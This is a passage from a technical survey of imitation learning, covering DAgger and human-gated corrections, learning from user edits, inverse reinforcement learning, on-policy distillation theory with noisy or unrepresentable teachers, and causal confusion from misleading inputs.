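The demonstrator in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of any button press. On stages averaging 4,200 to 4,300 units, Mario travelled an average of 2,980 units under the plain version of DAgger. Halving the demonstrator's share of control each round, instead of removing it after the first, raised the average to 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that the plain version may have collected too much early data with Mario stuck in one place. Both versions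 learned to get past the obstacles that had trapped the ordinary imitator, but they covered only about 70% of the average stage, on a difficulty level that is fairly easy for people.

The gain was smaller in a third test, reading handwritten words letter by letter. Each prediction used the image of the letter and the program's guess at the previous one. Accuracy was 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter and 85.5% with DAgger. Since the image usually identifies the letter, a wrong guess has a limited effect on the next one.

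### Human teachers

The Mario planner gives the same answer whether or not the game carries it out, but a person at a steering wheel may not. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, explain that people rely on seeing how a vehicle responds and lose that feedback when turning the wheel has no effect. When control switches at random between person and network, the car seems to lag behind the wheel, and people change how they steer or overcorrect. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) reports that people's labels for states the robot had reached could be "highly inconsistent". It also suggests that ordinary demonstrations may work about as well as DAgger-style labelling for deep networks with enough data, whereas the game controllers were much simpler linear models.

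HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the person decide when the network drives. The network drives the car until the person sees it entering a dangerous situation. The person then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control when ready. Only the person's actions during the takeover go into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated stationary cars on a two-lane road. All the methods started with the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 labels, and then collected up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. Over 5,000 recorded test steps, the policy trained by behaviour cloning had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are too small to support firm conclusions. They had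 more data from simulation, where HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in later rounds as the network gained more control, possibly because the quality of the human labels had declined.

DAgger labels every state the learner visits, including those where it first starts to drift off course. With takeovers, the labels begin only after the person has noticed a problem and reacted, so they may teach the learner to recover from problems but not to avoid them. Takeovers are also unsuitable where people cannot recognise danger quickly enough to act.

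*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when people intervene. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. They tended to intervene when the robot's prospects of success had stopped improving, or had got worse, over the preceding steps. The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not they intervened. An intervention therefore usually means that the robot has made no progress for a while, and doesn't show that its last action was the mistake.

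The corrections were also worse than human demonstrations of the same tasks. They often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. Training a policy to imitate them directly can therefore push it toward two conflicting strategies.

### Teaching a robot to try again

RaC gives operators stricter instructions. When failure seems close, the operator moves the robot back to a familiar position and then completes the current part of the task. The run ends there, because anything later would start from a situation the robot had not reached by itself. The display shows the operator where the robot's grippers usually were during the original demonstrations. Training is still plain imitation, using the original demonstrations, the interventions and any runs the robot completed without help.

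The best-known comparison uses a task in which a two-armed robot puts a shirt on a hanger and hangs it on a rack. Hu and colleagues succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials, using five hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, had reached 75% with 5,345 demonstrations, about 89 hours of data. Sixty trials are too few to show that 78.3% is better than 75%, and the robots and networks were different, but Hu and colleagues used far less data. On their own robot, they found that RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting more full demonstrations, and that it also outperformed takeovers in the style of HG-DAgger.

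It is often easier for a robot to return to a starting position than to complete the next step. For example, it can start to insert a hanger from many positions, but only a few movements get the hanger into the shirt's collar. If each attempt independently succeeds 60% of the time, three attempts raise the chance of success to about 94%. Ordinary demonstrations rarely teach robots to go back and retry. Hu and colleagues found a recovery in only 3.68% of episodes in a sample of DROID, a large robot dataset. Retrying doesn't help, however, when the failure is irreversible, such as when the robot has torn the shirt.

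RaC and Q-OIL may seem to conflict on whether corrections are worth copying. This may be because RaC's operators followed a fixed procedure, while Q-OIL's participants stepped in as they saw fit. Teegavarapu and colleagues address imperfect corrections by combining them with reinforcement learning. Their method gives the robot a small bonus for the actions a person took during an intervention, which steers it towards those actions without making it copy them closely. A real robot using this method put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, but never succeeded when the bonus was removed.

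An abrupt change of control can also disturb a robot physically, especially while it is pressing against something. In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), the policy instead keeps running while a person pushes the arm in the right direction. The system records how far the person's movement departs from the policy's command, and a second policy learns to add such adjustments.

### Correcting a language model

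When a language model works as an agent, a stronger model can take over to correct it instead of a person. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a student model starts a software task and an expert model replaces it at a random turn. The expert continues from the student's history, which is not labelled as another model's work. In one case, the student had spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. Training on the expert's continuation gives the student an example of what to do after such a bad start.

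*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes teacher and student turns within the same run. It reports better results on software engineering than both supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores every token the student writes. In long tasks, however, step-by-step correction can miss an early mistake that becomes visible only much later. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025), the teacher therefore reviews the complete run, then finds and corrects the first error, and the student continues from there.

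People more often correct a language model by editing its finished answer. Like other corrections, the edited text can serve as a demonstration or as evidence of a preference. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) also treat the amount a person had to change as something training should reduce.

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model to produce the edited text from the original prompt, but this loses part of the benefit of DAgger, which labels states that the model itself reached. Suppose a model drafts a hospital letter that reads, "The patient has no allergies. Start amoxicillin." The doctor changes it to "The patient is allergic to penicillin. Start doxycycline." The text before the first changed word is the model's own, so that change labels a state the model reached. After that, the context contains the doctor's words. The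 training example no longer contains the false statement about allergies, so it can't show the model what to do after making that statement.

A driver correcting a drift has to show how to steer out of it, but an editor can simply delete a mistake from a model's text. Fine-tuning on the edited text can make that mistake less likely, but it doesn't show the model how to notice and repair one. A heavily rewritten answer is close to an ordinary demonstration, because almost none of the model's own text remains.

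Misra and colleagues point out that edits may also improve an answer only partly, in which case imitating the result teaches the model to write mediocre answers. Learning from a preference requires only that the edited version be better than the draft. None of the three methods is best in every case, and in tests with simulated users, combining them generally worked better than using any one alone.

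Developers face a related difficulty when they train a model to do the editing. People leave most of an answer unchanged, so the model can predict most tokens correctly by copying the draft. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes a model trained on human edits that often returned the original answer unchanged, and suggests this shortcut as the likely reason.

Someone who sees only the final text also can't tell how the agent arrived at it. An agent that writes a false sentence may have opened the wrong file or misread the right one. Editing the sentence supplies the right answer but doesn't show which decision to change.

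The editor may also have information that the model's input lacks. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 sets of notes that an AI product drafted from medical visits and clinicians then edited. It estimates that over 45% of the sets contained at least one edit that the model's inputs did not support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that nobody mentioned during the visit. Fine-tuning on the edited note then trains the model to write a result that was not in its input.

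Because real clinical edits are private, Jeong and colleagues tested the effect with partly artificial ones. They had GPT-5.5 revise draft hospital summaries to match what clinicians had written about the same patients. Three small models trained on these revisions covered more of the clinicians' content but made more unsupported statements. One of them, Qwen-2.5-7B, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point accuracy scale.

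Removing the unsupported edits before training prevented most of the damage and kept much of the improvement in coverage. In a small check, nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. For eight of them, they found the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained without the unsupported edits did at least as well as the original for nine of the ten.

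### Learning a reward when nobody corrects

Every round of correction takes a person's time. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates the demonstrator's goal from the original demonstrations. It searches for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be a good choice, then trains the learner through practice to earn that reward.

A typical procedure starts with a guess at the reward and trains a policy to earn as much of it as possible. It then compares the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, raising the reward for whatever the demonstrators do more often than the policy and lowering it for whatever they do less often. These steps repeat until the policy behaves like the demonstrators.

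For a learner driving a van, the inferred reward might be high in the middle of the lane and low near the verge. If the learner drifts, it can then learn by trial and error that steering back earns more reward, even if no demonstration shows a recovery. The reward provides feedback in the states the learner reaches, as the demonstrator does in DAgger.

Adversarial imitation tries to match the demonstrator's situations and actions more directly. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner earns a reward for producing pairs that look like the demonstrator's. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known version in 2016. With a perfect classifier, one common form of the reward is

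reward(s, a) = log( frequency of (s, a) in the demonstrations / frequency of (s, a) in the learner's runs )

If driving straight ahead near the verge makes up 1% of the demonstrations and 5% of the learner's steps, the reward for it is log(0.2), or about −1.6. The learner can improve its score by doing this less often. When the frequencies match everywhere, the reward is always zero and the learner has nothing left to correct. The final classifier therefore doesn't contain a description of the goal that would be useful for another task.

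In both approaches, the learner must be able to act, either in the real world or in a good simulator, and it often needs a very large number of attempts. These mostly take computing time for a chatbot, but they can be dangerous for a car, because the early attempts may be poor and nobody may be ready to take the wheel. Inverse reinforcement learning also needs an assumption about how the demonstrator's choices relate to the reward. If it assumes perfect driving, for instance, it will treat a tired driver's slow reactions as intentional.

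Even perfect demonstrations don't determine the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than another. Doubling every reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. If we pay a walker an extra pound for every metre climbed and charge a pound for every metre descended, the rewards for individual steps change, but the best route between two points stays the same because every route earns the same extra amount.

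A common way to narrow the choice is to assume that demonstrators take better routes more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the total reward. If the reward were zero, they would then wander at random, which real demonstrations rule out. The reward for climbing remains possible because it doesn't affect how routes between the same points compare.

That ambiguity is harmless as long as the best behaviour stays the same, but some other rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to different behaviour elsewhere. If every recorded lane is three metres wide, a reward for driving in the middle and a reward for staying 1.5 metres from the right-hand edge both fit. In a four-metre lane, the van's position would differ by half a metre depending on which reward it followed. A single correction in the wider lane could show which one the driver had in mind, while more practice on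 the original road would not.

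## Training on the learner's own outputs: when it beats fixed examples

A student model that learns from a teacher model can get feedback on every token it writes, which would be far too much work for a person to give. On-policy distillation takes advantage of this. In the common form, each round goes as follows:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a complete answer, sampling each token from its own probabilities.
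2. The teacher processes the same text and calculates, at each position, how likely it would have been to choose the student's token.
3. Each token gets a score, the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

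Suppose the student has begun its answer to the question about Australia's capital with "It is". It now gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.25, while the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.95. Writing "Sydney" would score log(0.01/0.6), or about −4.1, and writing "Canberra" would score log(0.95/0.25), or about 1.3. The average total score of the student's answers is −KL(student‖teacher), so raising it brings the student closer to the teacher. When the teacher's full probabilities are available, training can compare the two models' probabilities for every possible token at each position, instead of only for the token the student picked.

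According to *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a guide to the method by the AI company Thinking Machines, the main drawback of fine-tuning on a teacher's fixed answers is that the learner trains on contexts the teacher reaches rather than those it reaches itself.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* that on-policy distillation often beats training on the teacher's text, with much less data. In theory, it needn't have this advantage if the student can represent the teacher exactly. For that case, Foster and colleagues proved a guarantee for fixed demonstrations that doesn't weaken as the task gets longer, and interaction cannot improve on it in the worst case. Two papers from June 2026 explain the advantage by dropping different assumptions. In one the student cannot represent the teacher, and in the other the teacher makes mistakes.

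### A teacher the student cannot copy

In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) began with cases where the student could represent the teacher. They improved a model with reinforcement learning and used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The teacher and student have the same architecture, so some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly.

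| Task | What the model has to do | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 8, 3, 2 and 1 to make 24 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths word problems | Llama-3.2-3B, after some training on reasoning |
| DeepScaleR | Solve harder maths problems, including competition problems | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |

On all three tasks, supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers matched the teacher's accuracy. On-policy distillation was no more accurate and learned no faster. But fine-tuning fell well short when the examples came from elsewhere. For Countdown these were reference solutions, and for GSM8K they were answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that gets over 95% of the problems right.

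A teacher made from the student's own starting model is a source the student can represent, and it probably also writes like the student, which could make its answers easier to learn from than the outside examples. Zhang and colleagues did not run on-policy distillation with the outside teachers, and they rely on earlier studies to claim that it has an advantage in such cases.

An invented example shows how the advantage could arise. A teacher uses method A in 90% of its answers to a kind of problem and method B in the other 10%, and both always work. The student can carry out only B. It can begin an answer the way A begins, but it then makes mistakes, writing text that the teacher would produce in only one of every thousand attempts at A.

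Supervised fine-tuning rewards the student for choosing each method as often as the teacher does. The student then starts with A 90% of the time and gets only 10% of its answers right. On-policy distillation scores the failed attempts themselves:

| Student's behaviour | Right answers | KL(student‖teacher) |
|---|---|---|
| A in 90% of answers, B in 10% | 10% | 6.2 |
| Always B | 100% | 2.3 |

Always using B leaves the student far from the teacher, but much closer by this measure than the alternative does. The student reaches the lowest possible value, also about 2.3, by trying A in just under 1% of answers.

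A cleverer way of using the fixed examples would be to discard every answer that uses A. But only a tenth of the data would remain, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can always avoid this loss. For any procedure that learns from N of the teacher's answers alone, there is a task on which its expected shortfall is at least a constant times

min(1, C · log|Π| / N)

Here |Π| is the number of policies available to the student, and C measures how rarely the teacher gives the answers that the best student would give. In the example, C is 1/0.1, or 10. If the teacher used B once in a thousand answers, C would be 1,000. The result holds even when the whole answer counts as a single action, so it does not depend on errors building up over a long task.

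The corresponding guarantee for on-policy training depends on how often the starting model already gives good answers, because a student that never tries B gets no feedback on it.

### Whether the teacher's scores point the right way

A high-scoring teacher can be a poor one to imitate. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where any point on or above the horizontal axis counts as a success. The teacher's points scatter around (−2, 2). One student can centre its points only on the vertical axis. Its closest match to the teacher is (0, 2), where it succeeds 97.7% of the time. Another student can centre its points only on the diagonal through (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its closest match is (0, 0), where it succeeds half the time, although it could succeed almost always by moving further up the diagonal.

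Imitation works for the student on the vertical axis because that student can't copy the teacher's irrelevant preference for the left. In general, on-policy distillation helps if the teacher's probabilities track correctness, or if they depart from correctness only in ways that barely distinguish high-scoring students from one another.

The choice of teacher made a difference in a test on competition maths. A 1.5-billion-parameter student started at 25.0% accuracy. Distillation from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised this to 32.8%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a teacher of the same size, raised it only to 27.1%. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that a higher score isn't enough to make a good teacher. The teacher's way of reasoning must also be compatible with the student's, and it must have something new to offer.

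On-policy training doesn't always have an advantage, even when the teacher is much larger than the student. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into a 1-billion-parameter one on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. They varied only whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's.

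The direction of the KL divergence mattered more than who wrote the text. Minimising KL(teacher‖student) gave 71–73% whoever wrote the text, while KL(student‖teacher) gave 35–72%, depending partly on the learning rate. Comparisons that change both the text and the divergence can therefore make an effect of the divergence look like an effect of the student's text.

On-policy text raised accuracy by 10–15% on a harder version of Countdown that the student had not trained on. It also did better in one comparison on longer maths answers, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each condition of that comparison only once. In their main tasks, the teacher's answers averaged about 100 tokens, and the student may have been able to copy these well enough despite being smaller. A gap in size is therefore a poor test of whether the student can represent what it needs from the teacher.

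### A teacher that makes mistakes

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, keep the assumption that the student can represent good behaviour and suppose instead that the teacher sometimes slips. If π* is the policy of an ideal, clean demonstrator, the teacher actually follows

π_η(a | s) = (1 − η) · π*(a | s) + η · ν(a | s)

With probability η, the demonstrator's action comes from a noise distribution ν. The student sees only actions chosen with this noise but should end up performing as well as the demonstrator would without it.

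If the chance of noise at each step is η = 0.05, a 100-step trajectory is free of noise with probability 0.95^100, or about 1 in 169. This matters most when a noisy action leads to a state the demonstrator would never reach without noise. If the crucial decision comes at the last step and only a noise-free run reaches it, about 168 of every 169 recordings contain nothing about that decision.

Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of fixed trajectories needed grows exponentially with the horizon H once η is well above 1/H, even if the student knows η and ν exactly. At η = 1/H, about 37% of long trajectories are still clean, so the problem is mild.

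Interaction helps because the student's own actions determine which states the run reaches. As in DAgger, the teacher says what it would do in each state. If the teacher makes a mistake at step 10, the student doesn't have to follow it, so asking the teacher at step 11 is still useful. About 95 of the teacher's 100 answers in each run are then good, and the student can learn the usual answer by visiting similar states repeatedly.

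In the general case, leaving out constants, the required numbers of trajectories are

fixed demonstrations: ((1 − η)^(−H) − 1) / (η(1 − η)) · log|Π| / ε²

interaction: H² / (1 − η)² · log|Π| / ε²

where ε is the permitted distance between the student's runs and those of the clean demonstrator. The last factor is the same in both, so the table compares only the first, with η = 0.05:

| Steps | One clean trajectory in | Fixed demonstrations | Interaction |
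|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 | 38 | 440 |
| 100 | 169 | 3,500 | 11,000 |
| 200 | 28,500 | 600,000 | 44,000 |
| 500 | 140 billion | 2.9 trillion | 280,000 |

The bound for interaction is higher at 20 and 100 steps and far lower at 500. This bound may be higher than necessary, since the best known lower bound grows only in proportion to H. If the clean demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, the interactive bound can be independent of the horizon. This holds even when η and ν are unknown, as long as the right action stays more likely than any single wrong one.

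### Testing the noisy teacher

Sriraman and colleagues trained a small transformer to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write down the running total at each step. In the noisy condition, each of the teacher's tokens had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random digit. Everything after the first wrong total was random. Only about one fixed example in 340 was fully correct.

The student learned nothing from this teacher through supervised fine-tuning, even after more than a million trajectories, and standard on-policy distillation also failed. A variant called NAIL, in which the student always writes its most likely token instead of sampling, reached perfect accuracy. Sampling adds random errors, and in this experiment a single error made the rest of the teacher's feedback useless.

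This noise is deliberately harsh, because a real teacher can often recognise a wrong total and continue sensibly. In some milder conditions, a little noise helped supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data then covered a wider range of situations.

The second test used GSM8K, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the teacher and a 270-million-parameter one as the student. The noise came from raising the teacher's temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. At temperature 1 the teacher solved 60% of the problems. At temperature 4 it solved none, and its text often broke down into random characters. With the temperature-4 teacher, fine-tuning and standard on-policy distillation reduced the student's accuracy from 9% to 0%, while the NAIL variants raised it above 9%.

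With the temperature-1 teacher, every on-policy method clearly beat supervised fine-tuning, and the best reached about 40%. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the smaller model probably can't represent the larger one, so this result fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation better than their own. A model teacher's temperature is also easy to turn down, so the noisy-teacher theory matters more for errors that remain at sensible settings, such as those of a model whose training stopped too early.

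### Whether the two explanations conflict

The papers seem to disagree about teachers that share the student's architecture. Sriraman and colleagues start from reports that on-policy distillation beats fine-tuning in this case, whereas Zhang and colleagues found no difference. But their theories set the student different goals:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Sriraman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Can the student represent the teacher? | No | It can represent the clean demonstrator |
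| Quality of the teacher's behaviour | Can be perfect | Contains random slips |
| Standard for the student | The best policy available to it | The clean demonstrator |
| Role of the horizon | None | Cost of fixed data can grow exponentially |
| What the teacher supplies | The probability of the student's answer | One sampled action in each state |

Both are compatible with the theorem of Foster and colleagues. Fixed examples are enough if the student can represent the teacher and only has to match it, slips included. The addition task supports this, since supervised fine-tuning learned fastest when the teacher was clean. In the three experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the teachers came straight from reinforcement learning and the students were only trying to match them, so the teachers' slips would not have counted against fine-tuning.

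Both problems can occur together, as when a small student learns from a large teacher that is sometimes wrong. If on-policy training does better in such a case, the result doesn't show which problem caused the advantage. An experiment could separate them by keeping the architectures identical and varying only the teacher's error rate and the length of the answers, on ordinary reasoning tasks as well as addition.

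Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, complicate the case for interaction by showing that text written by the teacher can match the best possible guarantee for KL(student‖teacher), even when the student can't represent the teacher, if the text comes with the teacher's probabilities. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues, which applies to procedures that use only the answers, without the probabilities. The two results also use different measures of success. Liu and colleagues allow the student's final divergence to be several times the lowest achievable, and a student that far from the teacher might still choose the wrong method.

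### Why on-policy distillation can fail

Neither explanation does much to explain why the method is often unstable in practice. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the noisy-teacher theory. It cites findings that a teacher's guidance gets worse as the student's text gets longer, and that wrong answers sometimes receive higher average scores than right ones.

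Part of the difficulty comes from judging one model on text written by another. Liu and colleagues construct a case in which a good student would do badly in one situation but almost never gets into it, while a bad student gets into it all the time. When training compares the two on the bad student's text, the good one looks worse, so training can keep choosing the bad one. Their remedy is to give less weight to text that the student being judged would rarely have written.

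With several teachers, minimising KL(student‖teacher) brings another risk, because one confidently wrong teacher can outweigh a good one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one teacher gives the right one with probability 0.9 while another gives it with probability 0.001. A student that minimises its average KL(teacher‖student) gives the right answer 45% of the time. If it minimises the average KL(student‖teacher) instead, Di and colleagues show that its target is a geometric average of the teachers' probabilities, which gives only about 9%. The geometric average does better when the second teacher is merely undecided. If the teachers' probabilities are 0.99 and 0.5, it gives 91%, compared with about 75% for the ordinary average.

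Token scores can also leave a student without a complete example of how to recover. If the student makes an algebra mistake early, the teacher scores each later token but never writes out the corrected solution. Sun and colleagues therefore have the teacher guide whole steps along the student's answer. They report better results on both reasoning and agent tasks than with fine-tuning or ordinary on-policy distillation.

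### What carries over to human teachers

People also make mistakes, but they cannot give the probability that they would have written each of a student's tokens. The noisy-teacher theory, however, requires only one action from the teacher in each state, which a person could in principle supply by writing the next word.

Asking the teacher to choose an action may be better than asking how likely the teacher would be to choose the student's. Liu and colleagues prove that a student can need many more trials if the teacher reveals only the probability of the student's chosen action, rather than the probabilities of all the actions. If the student has picked a poor action, learning that the teacher would rarely choose it doesn't show what the teacher prefers, whereas the teacher's own choice does.

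In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) present a method that also needs only the demonstrator's actions. The student learns to estimate how much reward each action would bring if the demonstrator took over afterwards, even though it never observes rewards. With interaction, the student only has to be able to represent those values, not the demonstrator's policy. They prove that this isn't always enough when learning from fixed demonstrations. In simulated control tasks, their method beat DAgger and behaviour cloning by the widest margin when the student's network was much smaller than the expert's. The method might suit human teachers, since a model doesn't need to copy their exact habits, but the experiments used a network as the expert.

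The main obstacle is the amount of work. Labelling each state in a 300-word answer would take about 400 decisions, and the student would need new labels as it changed. Asking labellers for the next sentence or reasoning step instead would reduce the work but give less detailed feedback.

Human mistakes are also less random than the theory assumes. The student can still learn the right result when 30% of contractors make scattered arithmetic errors, because the right result remains the most common one. But if 60% share a misconception, the student will learn that instead, and more interaction won't help.

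For written demonstrations, it may take less work to correct the slips before training. In a 400-step answer, the exponential effect sets in at error rates well above 1/400, which is about one slip per answer. Many slips also do little damage, since a writer who misspells a word usually carries on correctly. A wrong total halfway through a calculation does more damage because every later line depends on it, so checking those steps first would remove the errors that do the student the most damage.

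## When the demonstrator and the learner see different things

Even a demonstrator who never makes mistakes can be hard to learn from if the learner has different information. The learner may receive an input that predicts the demonstrator's decisions but played no part in them, or the demonstrator may know something that the recordings leave out. The learner can ignore a misleading input, but it can't recover information missing from its inputs.

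### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of a misleading input. A car's dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but one gets the images with the dashboard blacked out. Both predict the driver's braking accurately. On the road, the network that can see the dashboard drives badly, because it has learned to brake when the light is on. When this network is in control, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network may never start braking for a pedestrian.

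Suppose the driver holds the pedal down for 50 frames, and the light in each frame shows what the driver did in the frame before. The light then predicts braking correctly in all but the first of those frames. The light is also much easier to detect in an image than a pedestrian. The log loss does not depend on whether the network has found the cause of an action, so a network can reach a very low loss by relying on the light.

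Testing the network on recordings held back from training doesn't reveal the mistake, because the driver was in control there too. The light stops being a good guide only when the network's own actions determine whether it is on. Extra input can therefore make driving worse, because it may add a cue that works only while the driver is in control.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the learner's input in two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and in three Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the imitators had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never caught up. In Pong, the imitator given the extra number predicted the demonstrator's moves better than the one without it, but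 played worse.

The same pattern appears without any planted cue. De Haan and colleagues cite a study by Wang and others in which networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with or without a record of the car's recent positions:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
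| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a lot between tests, but the other measures of driving also favoured the network without history.

### Repeating the last action

A driver's past actions are a particularly common misleading cue. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car waiting at a red light that turns green. If the recording has 100 frames and the driver switches once from the brake to the accelerator, a policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is right in all but one frame, but on the road it keeps braking and never sets off. A network can learn this habit even without a dashboard light, because it can often work out the previous action by comparing the last two images.

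Wen and colleagues looked for the habit in six simulated robots whose policies received the last two observations. They tried to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. In every task, the imitator was easier to predict than its expert, with a prediction error about eight times smaller for a one-legged hopper and 38 times smaller for a humanoid. The more predictable an imitator was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to earn. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

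These results bear on why policies with a memory often perform poorly. Lazzati and colleagues blamed the combination of many possible histories and few demonstrations. But Wen and colleagues point out that adding history often improves predictions on held-out demonstrations while making the behaviour worse. If the policies were just overfitting to a small number of demonstrations, those predictions should have got worse too.

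### Removing a misleading cue

De Haan and colleagues proposed using experiments to find out which inputs matter. They train one network to act on any subset of its inputs, with the rest switched off, then search for the subset that works best. The learner can try different subsets and compare the total rewards, or the demonstrator can say what to do in the states where the choice of subset changes the action most. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion subsets, so the method estimates how much each input contributes instead of testing every combination.

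In MountainCar and Hopper, a few dozen trial runs were enough to pick out the right inputs. Asking the demonstrator also helped there, and took far fewer answers than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands to reach similar rewards in Hopper. In the Atari games, asking the demonstrator was ineffective. The method also needs inputs that separate the misleading cue from the real causes. With images, another network must first compress each image into a short list of features, and the cue may not end up in a feature of its own.

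Wen and colleagues' remedy needs only recordings, but the developer has to know in advance that the previous action is the problem. They train a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features and the current action, and they train the policy's features to make this prediction harder. Because the second network already receives the current action, the policy can keep the information that the two actions share, which it needs for choosing well, and loses only the remaining information about the previous action.

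Another option is to control how each run starts. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) do this to find inputs that the learner should ignore. Their method needs no further help from the demonstrator and no reward signal. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never discards an input that influenced the demonstrator. They tested it on two simple control systems.

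*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) observes that nobody has shown a fix for one of these cases to work for another. It lists several more cases, including driving policies that learn from the car's speed that a stopped car stays stopped, and general-purpose robot policies that respond to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It also notes that some researchers describe the problem as distribution shift rather than confusion about causes. DAgger can help under either description. When the learner fails to brake for a pedestrian, the demonstrator labels that image "brake" even though the light is off, so the light no longer reliably predicts braking.

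### A demonstrator who knows where the prize is

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The demonstrator knows which door it is behind and always opens that door. The recordings show the choice and the result but not what the demonstrator knew. About half read "left, prize" and the rest read "right, prize".

A model trained to predict these recordings will give each door a probability of one half. After "left", it will predict a prize with certainty. Both predictions are correct as long as the demonstrator is choosing. If the model chooses for itself, it picks a door at random, say the left one, and then continues as if the prize were certain to be there. The real chance is still one half:

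P(prize on left | demonstrator chose left) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

P(prize on left | learner chose left at random) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

If, before opening the door, the demonstrators always announced that they had won, the learner will do the same and be wrong half the time.

This is essentially the example in *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), with doors in place of boxes. The paper calls the error a self-delusion, because the model treats its own guess as evidence about the world. The prize's location is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the demonstrator's choice and the result. It does not influence a choice made at random.

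The error can also keep a learner from discovering that it is wrong. Ortega and colleagues consider five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the rest 25%. The demonstrator knows which is best but is a little careless, choosing it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The learner starts with a 20% belief that any given machine is the best. Using their probabilities, its belief in a machine it has just played should change as follows:

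| | If its own choice counts as evidence | If only the result counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 20% | 20% |
| After a win | 82% | 43% |
| After a loss | 33% | 8% |

A learner that treats its own choice of machine as evidence becomes more confident in that machine even after losing on it. Its chance of choosing the same machine again rises from 20% to 27%, whereas it would fall to 14% if the learner counted only the result. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each version. When the learner made this error, it settled on a wrong machine in two runs, and in one of those it chose that machine in 19 of the 20 rounds. Without the error, it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs.

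### Treating one's own actions as interventions

The remedy is to learn from the results of one's own actions but not from having chosen them. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for the result. The two ways of updating beliefs are

after watching the demonstrator: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

after acting oneself: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and do(a) marks the action as an intervention, imposed from outside the process that produced the recordings. The factor P(a | θ), the probability that the demonstrator would take the action given θ, then drops out.

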